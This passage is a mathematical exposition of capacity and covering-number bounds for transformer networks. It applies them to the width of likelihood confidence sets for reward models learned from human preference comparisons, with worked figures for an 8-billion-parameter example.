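Karpinski and Macintyre's bound for sigmoid networks rests on Khovanskii's theorem, and their method covers other architectures too. Suppose s smooth functions determine a network's yes-or-no answer, and no set of up to W equations formed from them has solutions in more than B connected pieces. The equations are in the parameters, and they may come from different inputs. The VC dimension is then at most

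$$2\log_2 B + (16 + 2\log_2 s)\,W.$$

Because log₂ B grows as q², the square of the number of exponentials goes straight into the capacity bound.

### A bound that grows with the square of the parameters

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, start from a general result in Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett's 1999 textbook, which they restate as their Theorem 12. Let an algorithm take W real parameters and an input, and return 0 or 1 in at most t steps. Each step may be an exponential, an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, a jump that depends on comparing two numbers, or the output of 0 or 1. Then

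$$\text{VC dimension} \le t^2\,W\big(W + 19\log_2(9W)\big).$$

If no more than q of the steps are exponentials, it is also true that

$$\text{VC dimension} \le \big(W(q+1)\big)^2 + 11\,W(q+1)\big(t + \log_2(9W(q+1))\big).$$

The theorem applies to any architecture whose output such an algorithm can compute. A softmax transformer with L layers and H heads per layer, run on T tokens, computes one exponential per head and pair of tokens in each layer, so the number of exponentials q is of order LHT².

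Their Lemma 13 puts these counts into the second inequality. Let S be the size of each head, E the length of the vector at each position and F the width of the feed-forward layers. The lemma states that, up to constants,

$$\text{VC dimension} \lesssim (HS+F)^2E^2H^2L^4,$$

and that the same expression bounds the pseudo-dimension. A third part bounds the log covering number on m inputs, after clipping the outputs to between −K and K, by this expression times log(mK/ε).

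The number of parameters is of order (HS + F)EL, so the expression is equivalent to W²H²L². The input length is missing because Jiao and colleagues let the constants depend on T and on the number of features per token. That suits their purpose, which is to estimate a function of a fixed number of inputs from more and more data. Restoring T from their count of the exponentials turns the leading term into

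$$(W\,L\,H\,T^2)^2.$$

At fixed depth, the capacity of a hard-attention network grows in proportion to W, up to logarithms, but the softmax bound grows as W². Jiao and colleagues attribute the suboptimal convergence rate in their regression theorem to this difference. The effect shows even in small problems, such as estimating a function of two variables with bounded slope. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the squared error falls as one over the cube root of the number of independent observations, while the best possible rate is one over the square root. Reducing the squared error to 0.01 would take a million observations by their bound, compared with 10,000 at the optimal rate.

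### A bound that grows with the fourth power of input length

Dooley and colleagues hold the architecture fixed, including the number of parameters, layers and heads, and ask how capacity grows with input length. They prove that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer is at most a constant times T⁴. (They write n for the input length, and their constant may depend on everything else about the network.)

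To apply the two theorems above, Dooley and colleagues have to put a transformer into a form that satisfies them. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem requires smooth functions, and a ReLU has a kink at zero, so they write the network's output as a list of cases, one for every on/off pattern of the ReLUs. The number of cases is exponential in T, but the bound depends only on its logarithm.

Khovanskii's theorem requires polynomials in the variables and in exponentials of linear functions. The scores in a transformer are not linear in the parameters, so each score becomes a new variable with an equation that defines it. Each attention weight also becomes a new variable z. Instead of writing z as a ratio, the proof uses the equation

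$$z_{ij}\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}} = e^{s_{ij}},$$

where s is a score. Similar substitutions remove the square roots and divisions in layer normalisation. A fixed network then has of order T² exponentials, and squaring that number gives T⁴.

The constant depends on W because Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem allows up to W equations at once. Each equation may concern a different input and so have its own set of exponentials, so the total can reach WLHT². Substituting this into 2 log₂ B gives a leading term of (WLHT²)², the same as from Theorem 12. Both bounds have the same quadratic dependence on the number of exponentials, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

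Dooley and colleagues use the same method to limit digit-packing. As a number x runs from 0 to 1, its bth binary digit alternates between 0 and 1 across 2^b intervals. They show that, for a fixed transformer that reads x as part of its input, the values of x that give a positive output at input length T form at most 2^(CT⁴) separate pieces, for some constant C. So if b grows faster than T⁴, no such transformer can output digit b for every input length. At 4,096 tokens, T⁴ is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, so the bound does not limit how many digits a number can usefully hold in practice.

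### An 8-billion-parameter network

The table assumes W = 8 billion, L = 32, 32 heads and T = 4,096, sets all unspecified constants to one, and uses natural logarithms.

| Bound | Value | Value with T doubled |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without attention, WL log W | 5.8 × 10¹² | 5.8 × 10¹² |
| Hard attention, LW log(TW) | 8.0 × 10¹² | 8.1 × 10¹² |
| Softmax, Lemma 13 with T treated as a constant | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
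| Softmax, (WLHT²)² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁴¹ |

Setting constants to one is crude, but for hard attention the result can be checked against the proof. With 14,000 ReLUs per layer, each layer's two Warren factors contribute about 104W to the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings. Over 32 layers, shattering becomes impossible at about 2.7 × 10¹³ inputs, roughly three times the figure in the table. Slightly more than half of this larger figure comes from attention. Replacing L with the effective depth would halve the result if the parameters are spread evenly. A figure near 10¹³ is therefore a fair summary of what the method can prove.

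Theorem 12 gives explicit constants for softmax. There are 32 × 32 × 4,096² exponentials, or 17.2 billion. Multiplying that count by W and squaring the product gives 1.9 × 10⁴⁰. A forward pass takes about 7 × 10¹³ arithmetic steps, so the second term is near 10³⁵, which is negligible. The theorem's first inequality, which doesn't count exponentials separately, gives more than 10⁴⁷. Causal masking roughly halves the number of exponentials, which reduces the bound of 1.9 × 10⁴⁰ to 4.7 × 10³⁹.

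The figure of about 10⁴⁰ comes from restoring the factors that each softmax paper absorbs into constants, which are T⁴ in Lemma 13 and everything except T⁴ in Dooley and colleagues' theorem. Neither paper gives a figure near that size.

Scoring two responses also increases the bound more here than it did for ReLU networks. A second pass through the same weights doubles the number of exponentials, which quadruples the bound.

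### How well the theorems match deployed models

Developers usually build reward models from large language models that use softmax attention and several other features the simplest theorems don't cover. These models normalise the vectors in each layer. Their feed-forward units usually have smooth activations and are often gated, meaning that one linear function of the input multiplies the activation of another. Many also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions.

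| Feature | Yang and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues | Dooley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hard | Softmax | Softmax |
| Feed-forward units | ReLU; gated ReLU at a higher cost | ReLU | ReLU |
| Normalisation | None | None | Layer normalisation |
| Position vectors added to the input | Fixed | Learned | Fixed or learned |
| Rotary positions | Not treated | Not treated | Not treated |
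| Quantities absorbed into constants | None | T, features per token | Everything except T |

**Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its size, which involves a square root. The output is then no longer one of the polynomials that Yang and colleagues count, and their architecture omits normalisation. Theorem 12 does not cover it directly either, because the permitted steps do not include square roots. Dooley and colleagues can include it because the standard formula adds a small positive constant under the root, which keeps the function smooth.

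Smooth activations such as SiLU, which multiplies z by the logistic function σ(z), also fall outside the hard-attention proof, but they add relatively little to the softmax bound. In the example, one exponential per unit and token adds 1.8 billion exponentials to the 17.2 billion for attention, which raises the bound from Theorem 12 by about 22%. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study softmax transformers that predict from examples in their input. They show that a large enough one, trained on enough data, can come arbitrarily close to the best predictor when its activation is ReLU, GELU (another smooth activation) or SiLU. This supports learnability in principle, but it does not give a bound in terms of W, L and T.

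**Gated units** multiply two functions of the parameters, so the degree of the output roughly doubles with each layer. Yang and colleagues note that for gated ReLUs this adds a factor of L to the bound's dependence on depth. At 32 layers, however, the higher degrees raise the figure calculated above by much less than a factor of 32, from 2.7 × 10¹³ to about 3.4 × 10¹³, because the logarithm of the degree is still no larger than the other logarithms in the bound.

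Rotary position embeddings should not worsen the capacity bounds. Their angles are fixed in advance, so the rotation only multiplies queries and keys by constants. In a hard-attention network, the scores remain polynomials of the same degree once the earlier switches are fixed, and a softmax network needs no additional exponentials.

No theorem here gives a bound near 10¹³ for the softmax networks that developers use. The hard-attention result is the natural one to use in later estimates, but applying it to a softmax reward model is an assumption.

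### The open gap

The lower bounds for softmax are far below the upper bound of about 10⁴⁰. Yang and colleagues' retrieval construction still works with softmax, because one position scores highest in each lookup. Multiplying the query weights by a large enough constant puts almost all the softmax weight on that position, and on a finite set of inputs the remaining error becomes too small to change a label. Some softmax transformers therefore have capacity of order LW log(TW/L). For the 8-billion-parameter network, this is about 7 × 10¹² with the constant set to one, roughly 27 orders of magnitude below the upper bound.

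Dooley and colleagues give a lower bound proportional to T with a single set of trained weights. Their transformer counts the ones in a string of zeros and ones, and its position vectors store the answer for each possible count. Changing the answers means changing those vectors, which are in effect extra parameters whose number grows with T. The construction doesn't transfer to a model with rotary positions, which has no such vectors to adjust.

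Nobody knows where between these limits the true capacity lies. Jiao and colleagues say it is an open question whether the upper bounds for networks with exponentials are optimal, and they cite a conjecture that the bounds can be improved. Dooley and colleagues note that Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag left a similar gap for recurrent networks in 1998, which appears to remain open. Removing the square would not be enough by itself, since WLHT² is already 1.4 × 10²⁰.

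All these bounds allow the weights to be arbitrary real numbers. A 16-bit weight can store at most 16 binary labels, so a deterministic network with W such weights cannot shatter more than 16W inputs. For 8 billion parameters, this limit is 1.3 × 10¹¹ inputs, whatever the attention mechanism. The softmax bound is therefore far too high for any network in ordinary numerical precision.

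## Three ways to turn capacity into a covering number

For an infinite class, the union bound uses a log covering number, or its bracketing counterpart, in place of log M. The three usual ways to get one are to convert the pseudo-dimension, lay a grid over the weights, or count the bits that store them. For the same network, the resulting values differ by factors of thousands or more, and some of the covers are not useful for likelihood theory.

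The running example is a network with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 units, trained on n = 300,000 comparisons. Its reward differences lie between −4 and 4, a range of B = 8. The tolerance ε is 1/n, so errors of size ε add up to at most 1 over the dataset.

### Converting the pseudo-dimension

The standard conversion comes from Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook. It treats two functions as the same if their outputs differ by at most ε at each of n given inputs, no matter what they do elsewhere. The uniform covering number, which *Deep Neural Newsvendor* (2023) defines in an analysis of inventory decisions, is the size of the cover for the worst choice of n inputs. For functions with range B and pseudo-dimension d, it satisfies

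$$N \le \left(\frac{e\,n\,B}{\varepsilon\, d}\right)^{d} \qquad \text{when } n \ge d.$$

This is Sauer's bound with an extra factor of B/ε, the number of output levels that the tolerance can tell apart.

The range has to be finite, but a network's raw output is unbounded, so we can clip the output to an interval. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) uses the fact that clipping cannot raise the pseudo-dimension, because it never reverses the order of two outputs.

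The bound works well for small classes. Linear functions of two features with an intercept have d = 3, which gives a log covering number of about 82 nats on 300,000 inputs. For the ReLU network with 2,817 parameters and three hidden layers, d is at most about 115,000, and the bound is 1.9 million nats, or 6.4 nats per comparison.

### When capacity exceeds the number of comparisons

For the 8-billion-parameter network, WL log W gives d ≈ 6 × 10¹². The quantity in brackets is then 0.33, its logarithm is −1.12, and the log covering number is −6.7 trillion nats. This result is invalid because a covering number cannot be less than 1. The formula requires n to be at least d, and here n is 20 million times too small.

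With 300,000 comparisons, the negative result makes the mistake easy to spot. With a million, the same formula gives 7.7 × 10¹² nats, which looks reasonable. That happens to be a true upper bound, but it is nearly half a million times larger than necessary.

The valid bound for small n doesn't involve d at all. Place grid points ε apart across the range of 8, which takes 2.4 million points. Choosing one point for each comparison gives (B/ε)ⁿ combinations, and every function in the class is within ε of one of them on the data. The log covering number is therefore at most

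$$n\,\log(B/\varepsilon) = 300{,}000 \times 14.7 \approx 4.4 \text{ million nats}.$$

The bound stops growing at this level, about 15 nats per comparison, however large the network becomes. This ceiling holds for any class of functions with this range, so it contains no information about the network. It is also very loose, since a reward function that gets every comparison wrong by the full margin of 4 loses only about 4 nats per comparison.

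Theorists who use covers on the data often combine them across tolerances. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) restates a standard bound on how well a class can fit random signs. The bound integrates the square root of (log N)/n over the tolerance. If log N grows in proportion to n, n cancels and more comparisons no longer improve the bound.

Another version of the conversion has no sample size in it. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) measures the distance between functions by their average difference under a probability distribution, using q-th powers. For any distribution, the log covering number is at most a constant times

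$$q\,W L \log W \,\log(B/\varepsilon),$$

leaving out a smaller term for the number of inputs. With q = 1 and the constant set to one, the example gives 8.8 × 10¹³ nats. As q grows, the distance approaches the largest difference at any input, and the bound grows without limit. No pseudo-dimension bound can cover that case, since thresholds on a line have pseudo-dimension 1 and no finite cover under the largest difference.

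### A grid over the weights

Rounding every weight to a fine grid gives a cover that holds at every input, just as it did for linear functions. With k grid points per weight and W weights, the cover has at most k^W members. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the general principle that a map which enlarges distances by at most a fixed factor turns a cover of the weights into a cover of the functions. The larger that factor is, the finer the grid has to be.

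Take layers of width k with weights no larger than A, and let rounding move each weight by at most δ. Suppose one layer's outputs have size at most s and contain errors of at most e. Each unit in the next layer adds up k products of a weight and an output, plus a constant, so its error is at most

$$kA\,e + (ks+1)\,\delta.$$

The first term is the old error passing through the weights, and the second is the new rounding error. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the bound also holds after the activation.

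With A = 1, the outputs and the errors can both grow by a factor of about k at every layer. The outputs entering layer i can be as large as about kⁱ⁻¹, so rounding that layer's weights adds an error of about kⁱδ. The remaining layers multiply it by about k^(L−i), which makes each layer's contribution about k^L δ. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, restate a precise version: for inputs between 0 and 1, the total error is at most

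$$L\,(k+1)^{L}A^{L-1}\,\delta.$$

In the example, this factor is about 10¹¹⁷. To keep the output error below 1/300,000, the grid spacing must be about 10⁻¹²³, or 408 binary digits after the point. A weight between −1 and 1 then has about 2⁴⁰⁹ possible values, so each weight contributes 283 nats and the network total is 2.3 × 10¹² nats.

The number of digits grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the log covering number is roughly WL log k. This has the same form as the pseudo-dimension bound, but deriving it doesn't require counting regions or sign patterns.

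Nearly all of this bound comes from the assumption that errors grow by a factor of k at each layer. If no layer enlarged errors and every layer kept its outputs below 1, the total error would be at most L(k + 1)δ. The same calculation would then give about 2 × 10¹¹ nats, less than a tenth of the original bound, and the result would depend on depth only through a logarithm.

### Shen's formula with real sizes

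Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, derives an explicit version of the weight-grid bound. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to reward models with weights between −1 and 1. In the notation used here, they quote it as

$$N \le \frac{\left(2^{L+5}(L+1)\,k^{L}/\varepsilon\right)^{W}}{(k!)^{L}}.$$

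The logarithm of the numerator is W times a sum of four terms.

| Factor | Nats per parameter |
|---|---|
| k^L | 266.2 |
| 2^(L+5) | 25.6 |
| 1/ε | 12.6 |
| L + 1 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **307.9** |

Multiplying by 8 billion gives about 2.5 × 10¹² nats. The tolerance accounts for only 4% of this, so changing ε from 1/300,000 to 1/3,000,000 makes little difference.

Some of the inputs to this calculation are debatable, but the following changes are all small compared with the total. The version that Luo and colleagues quote leaves out a factor for the number of input features, which would add at most 3% here. Raising the cap on the weights from 1 to 10 would add 78 nats per parameter, or 25%. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar bound for smooth activations, which comes to 333 nats per parameter with 4,096 input features and slopes of at most 1.

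A bigger problem is that Shen's formula describes fully connected networks. Such a network with 32 layers of 4,096 units has only about 540 million parameters. A transformer of the same depth and width reaches 8 billion because each layer contains several large matrices. Multiplying by several matrices in a row can amplify errors more than multiplying by one.

Luo and colleagues also use a separate subnetwork for each possible response, which multiplies the log covering number by the number of responses. This is fine for choosing between two actions but would make the bound useless for text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. A reward model reads the response as part of its input and uses the same weights for every response, so the formula needs to be applied only once.

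### How little the symmetries save

The denominator in Shen's formula comes from symmetry. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of k units has up to k! equivalent arrangements, and the cover needs only one.

Shen points out that 128! is about 10²¹⁵, but the union bound uses its logarithm, which is only 496 nats. For the 2,817-parameter network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, Shen's bound is about 63,000 nats if the input vectors have length at most 1, so the factor of 128! reduces the bound by 0.8%.

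The denominator's relative effect is even smaller in large networks. For 32 layers of 4,096 units, it divides the covering number by about 10^416,000. This lowers the logarithm by 960,000 nats, which is one part in 2.6 million of the logarithm's total.

Shen leaves out other symmetries, such as doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving those out of it. Attention has a larger symmetry, because only the product of the query and key matrices matters. With 1,024 heads of size 128, this makes about 17 million parameters redundant, or 0.2% of the network. Shen acknowledges that all these bounds grow with the number of parameters and can still be vacuous for very large networks.

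### Softmax is less of a problem for a weight grid

The region-counting argument does not apply to softmax attention, and the alternative gave a bound near 10⁴⁰ for the example network. A weight grid can be used with softmax because it only requires that small changes in the weights cause limited changes in the output. The exponentials in softmax meet this requirement as long as the weights and inputs are bounded.

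The amplification factors for transformers are very large, though. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) derives one for a two-block transformer that grows as the 22nd power of a dimension D and the 25th power of the cap on the weights. The first block's feed-forward width is at most 2D. With D = 4,096, the 22nd power alone contributes 183 nats per parameter, whereas two ordinary ReLU layers of that width would contribute about 17.

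For deeper transformers, *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an amplification factor that includes the width raised to the power 18L². With L = 32 layers, this term adds 153,000 nats per parameter to the log covering number, bringing it above 10¹⁵. That is at least 500 times the figure from Shen's formula, but still about 25 orders of magnitude below the softmax bound on the pseudo-dimension.

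Input length matters much less than in the softmax capacity bounds. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) proves a log covering bound that does not depend on document length. Attention returns a weighted average, and averaging over more tokens does not enlarge an error in their values. By contrast, a cover of every possible next-token predictor would need a separate entry for each possible document, and there are 10^20,480 documents of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000.

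The grid argument requires a cap on the size of the weights, because no finite grid can cover an unbounded range. The pseudo-dimension argument needs no cap, which Jiao and colleagues present as an advantage of their sample-complexity bounds.

### Whether the depth factor is real

A grid gives only an upper bound, and a cleverer cover might need far fewer functions. Ou and Bölcskei show that for ReLU networks this is not so. When the width and depth are both at least 60 and the weights have a cap of A, they prove that the log covering number lies between two constant multiples of

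$$k^2 L \,\log\!\left(\frac{(k+1)^{L}A^{L}}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Since a fully connected network has about k²L parameters, this is again of order WL log k. The example has only 32 layers, which is below the threshold of 60, but Ou and Bölcskei chose that threshold for convenience and say it could be improved.

Their lower bound uses piecewise linear functions of a single input. A network can join about as many segments as it has parameters and set the height of each joint almost independently. Extra layers then multiply all the heights by a factor of order k per layer. The number of distinguishable heights at each joint therefore grows exponentially with depth, so its logarithm grows linearly.

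The depth factor in the lower bound comes from very large outputs. A reward model whose differences stay within a range of 8 cannot produce them, so the argument does not directly apply to it.

The digit-packing networks do better here because they output only 0 and 1. If a network shatters v inputs, it can produce 2^v labellings, and any two of them differ by 1 at some input. No function can be closer than 1/2 to both, so a cover with tolerance below 1/2 needs at least 2^v members. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at least 0.69v, and v can be of order WL log(W/L). So limiting the range of the reward does not remove the depth factor, at least if the weights can be large. Neither construction shows what happens when both the weights and the reward are tightly limited.

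### Counting the stored bits

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With 16-bit weights, a network with W parameters has at most 2^(16W) possible settings, so it is one of at most that many functions. The logarithm is

$$16\,W\log 2 = 16 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 0.693 \approx 8.9\times10^{10}\text{ nats}.$$

This is log M for a finite class. It has no depth factor, tolerance or unspecified constants, and it assumes nothing about softmax, normalisation or the size of the weights. It requires only that the same stored weights always compute the same function. In the example it is 28 times smaller than the figure from Shen's formula, but it is still about 296,000 nats per comparison.

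The count depends on the precision of the model that produces the scores. Training often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, and a developer who scored with that copy would have to double the count to 1.8 × 10¹¹ nats. Rounding the finished model to 8 bits would halve the 16-bit figure.

Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound includes a depth factor that the bit count lacks, but the two are consistent because the lower bound concerns weights that can be any real number up to the cap. They also count networks with weights from a finite set and show that the logarithm of that count is at most 5k²L times the logarithm of the number of allowed values. Together, the two results imply that the number of bits per weight must grow in proportion to depth for these finite-weight networks to cover the real-valued class at every depth.

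In the example, the grid used 409 bits per weight, while a stored weight has 16. The grid's 2.3 × 10¹² nats is therefore about 25.6 times the 8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats from the bit count. Most real-valued networks in the class may have no 16-bit network within ε of them, but a guarantee about 16-bit reward models doesn't need to cover those networks, because training can only produce 16-bit ones. The likelihood argument still assumes that the class contains the true reward function, which a 16-bit network might only approximate.

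### From covers to brackets

Likelihood theory requires brackets, as Zhan and colleagues define them, that hold for every possible pair of responses, not only those in the data. A cover built from the pseudo-dimension cannot guarantee this, because it controls the outputs only at n inputs or on average and does not constrain them on a rare pair outside the data. The covers from the weight grid and the bit count hold at every input, so they do give brackets.

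| Method | Log covering number (nats) | Where the cover holds | Gives brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-dimension, average distance | 8.8 × 10¹³ | On average | No |
| Grid over outputs | 4.4 × 10⁶ | On the 300,000 comparisons | No |
| Grid over weights, Shen's formula | 2.5 × 10¹² | Everywhere | Yes |
| Stored 16-bit weights | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | Everywhere | Yes |

The smallest number in the table is therefore unusable for brackets, even before considering how little it says about the network.

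Widening each preference probability by ε/4 in both directions turns a cover of rewards into a set of brackets. For example, with ε = 0.1 and a cover accurate to 0.05 for each score, a member that gives a score difference of 1.2 has a preference probability of 0.769. Any reward function within 0.05 of that member at every input has a probability between 0.750 and 0.786. The bracket runs from 0.744 to 0.794 for the first outcome and from 0.206 to 0.256 for the second, a total width of 0.1.

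The scores have to be accurate to ε/2 instead of ε, which adds log 2 per parameter to the weight-grid bound. In the example, this adds 5.5 × 10⁹ nats, an increase of 0.2%. The stored-bits bound does not increase, because each function can serve as both ends of its own zero-width bracket.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a uniform cover is enough, without brackets. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is always between 0 and 1. So if two reward functions agree to within ε/2 on every response, their log-likelihoods differ by at most ε per comparison, or 1 nat over the whole dataset when ε = 1/n. Luo and colleagues use a cover directly in this way. They also allow other preference models, including Thurstone's, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution. The logarithm of that function gets steeper without limit as the preferred response's reward falls further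 below the other's, so they have to assume that rewards are bounded.

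## From covering numbers to the width of the confidence set

Zhan and colleagues turn a log bracketing number into a statement about every reward function in the likelihood confidence set. Let N be the bracketing number of the preference probabilities at tolerance 1/n, and set the radius to β = c_MLE log(N/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the set then contains the true reward function r\*, and every member r satisfies

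$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert P_r - P_{r^*}\rVert_1^2\Big] \le \frac{c\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

P_r is the pair of probabilities that r gives to the two possible choices. The L1 distance between two such pairs is the sum of the absolute differences for each choice. If r gives 0.8 and 0.2 and the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The expectation is over new comparisons from the same distribution as the dataset, so the theorem bounds an average error and allows a large error on a rare comparison.

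Zhan and colleagues assume that the class contains r\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the comparisons are independent. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a similar bound without the first assumption, but only for the best-fitting function. That bound has an extra term for the distance between the class and the truth, and more data does not shrink this term.

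### The unspecified constants

The theorem does not give values for the universal constants c_MLE and c, which do not depend on the class or the data. We need rough values for both to say when the bound becomes vacuous.

The proof nearly determines c_MLE, because the union bound over brackets gives a radius of log(N/δ) + log(2e). The second term is 1.7 nats, so c_MLE is barely above 1 for any large class.

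The constant c also depends on a lemma that Zhan and colleagues take from earlier work, with its own unspecified constant. For a finite class of M functions, other published inequalities can replace it. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which for preference probabilities p and q is

$$h^2(p,q) = 1 - \sqrt{pq} - \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

*A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) proves a bound that links this distance to the log-likelihood ratio. Applying its argument to n independent comparisons gives, for every r in the class at once,

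$$n\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] \le \tfrac12\big(\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big) + \log(2M/\delta).$$

For a member of the set with radius log(2M/δ), the right side is at most 1.5 log(2M/δ). The last step is to convert h² into L1 distance. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) proves that (p − q)² ≤ 4h², which would give c = 24. The sharper textbook inequality, (p − q)² ≤ 2h², gives c = 12.

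Zhan and colleagues do not give this value, and a more careful proof might lower it. The calculations below use 12, replace log(N/δ) with log(2M/δ), and keep the running example, with n = 300,000 and R = 4.

### When the constant reward enters the set

The squared L1 distance never exceeds 4, so the bound is vacuous once 12 log(2M/δ)/n reaches 4. In the example this happens at 100,000 nats. (With R = 4, preference probabilities stay between 0.018 and 0.982, so the largest possible value is really 3.72, and the threshold is about 93,000.)

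This test is too lenient, because a set can be useless long before it contains everything. Consider the reward function that gives every response the same score. It predicts 50% for every comparison, so its log-likelihood is exactly −n log 2, whatever people chose. It belongs to the set as soon as β reaches its shortfall from the best fit. If the best-fitting function in the class has an average loss of λ nats per comparison, the condition is

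$$\beta \ge n(\log 2 - \lambda).$$

For λ = 0.5, the threshold is 300,000 × 0.193, or about 58,000 nats. A perfect model would have a loss of 0.5 if people chose the better response 80% of the time on every pair.

The relevant λ is the lowest training loss any function in the class can reach, which may be far below the loss of the model a developer trained. If a network memorises every comparison and separates each pair by a gap of 4, its loss is 0.018 and the threshold rises to about 202,000 nats. The threshold can never exceed n log 2, about 208,000 nats, because no log-likelihood is above zero.

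A larger radius β admits worse functions. One of these is the best fit with the sign of every score reversed, which a network can produce by negating its output weights. If the best fit scores the chosen response higher by a gap z, the reversal lowers the log-likelihood of that comparison by exactly z, so the reversed function enters the confidence set when β reaches n times the average gap. If the best fit gives 80% to one response on every pair, and people agree with it 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39 in four cases out of five and −1.39 in the other. The average is 0.83, so once β reaches about 250,000 nats, the confidence set contains both the best estimate of what people want and its exact opposite.

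The whole class is inside at β = nR, or 1.2 million nats. The best a function can do on one comparison is a gap of R in the right direction and the worst is R in the wrong one, and

$$\log\sigma(R) - \log\sigma(-R) = R.$$

These thresholds follow from the definition of the set, so they do not depend on c. Zhan and colleagues do not state them. The radius for a large network is far larger than these thresholds. Counting stored bits gave 8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats for 8 billion parameters, about 74,000 times the radius that admits everything.

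The published inequality stops ruling out the constant reward at fewer nats than the confidence set does. In the 80% example, the constant reward is wrong by 0.3 on each of the two outcomes for every pair, so its squared L1 error is 0.6² = 0.36. With c = 12, the bound exceeds 0.36 from 9,000 nats, but the set excludes the constant reward up to 58,000. Between those values, the set still distinguishes the data from coin flips, but the theorem is too weak to prove it.

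### From probabilities to rewards

Policies are judged by reward, so an error in preference probability must be converted into an error in reward difference. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, where a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward difference. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 moves the probability only from 0.953 to 0.982, about an eighth as much. An error of one unit of reward is therefore harder to detect when the difference is far from zero.

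The slope is smallest at the largest allowed gap, where its reciprocal is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\sigma'(R)} = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}.$$

By the mean value theorem, an error in a reward difference is at most κ times the error in probability. The L1 distance counts the probability error twice, once for each choice, so the bound for every member of the set becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(\Delta_r-\Delta_{r^*})^2\Big] \le \frac{\kappa^2}{4}\cdot\frac{c\,\log(N/\delta)}{n},$$

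where Δ_r is the difference between the rewards that r gives the two responses. Zhan and colleagues publish this step with the factor of 1/4 absorbed into c.

At R = 4, κ is 56.6. The squared error is at most (2R)² = 64 whatever the data, so the bound on rewards becomes vacuous once the squared L1 bound reaches 0.080. The bound on probabilities becomes vacuous when the squared L1 bound reaches 4, which is 50 times larger. The bound on rewards therefore becomes vacuous at a log count of about 2,000 nats instead of 100,000. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 180 parameters has a log count of 2,000 nats.

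| R | κ | Squared L1 bound at which the reward bound is vacuous | Log count at n = 300,000, c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.71 | 17,600 nats |
| 4 | 56.6 | 0.080 | 2,000 nats |
| 6 | 405 | 0.0035 | 88 nats |
| 8 | 2,983 | 0.00012 | 2.9 nats |

In the last row, even a single-function class fails, because log(2/δ) is 3.7 nats at δ = 0.05. The bound is very loose in this case, since the class's only member is the true function, which has no error.

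The class of linear rewards with 20 weights of 16 bits each passes the test. Its log count is 222 nats, or 225 with the term for δ. The root-mean-square error in preference probability is then at most 0.047, small enough to be useful. The corresponding bound on reward differences is 2.7, out of a possible 8. Lowering this second bound to 0.5 would take 8.7 million comparisons.

This conversion assumes the worst slope on every pair, but many real comparisons are between responses with similar scores, where the factor is close to 4. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) avoid most of this looseness in a related problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses which pair to have compared. They note that κ exceeds 22,000 when individual rewards lie between −5 and 5. Their measure of difficulty accounts for the local slope, so κ multiplies only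 a lower-order term in their bound on the learner's total loss. However, the log covering number remains in the leading term, so handling the logistic function better does not remove the dependence on parameter count.

### Pessimistic policy choice

A policy here is a rule for choosing responses, such as a language model. Zhan and colleagues choose the policy whose gain over a reference policy is largest in the worst case:

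$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \text{set}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\Big).$$

The method must subtract the reference because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The usual reference is the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons. The method is called pessimistic because it evaluates each policy with the least favourable reward function that fits the data.

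Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer B in 80 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap in favour of B is 1.39, and its log-likelihood is 19.3 nats above that of a zero gap. The reference policy picks each response half the time, so always answering B increases expected reward by half the gap.

| Radius | Gaps in the set | Worst-case gain from always answering B |
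|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.65 to 2.25 | 0.32 |
| 20 nats | −0.02 to 3.33 | −0.01 |

At 5 nats the method answers B. At 20 nats it keeps the reference, even though B won four comparisons out of five.

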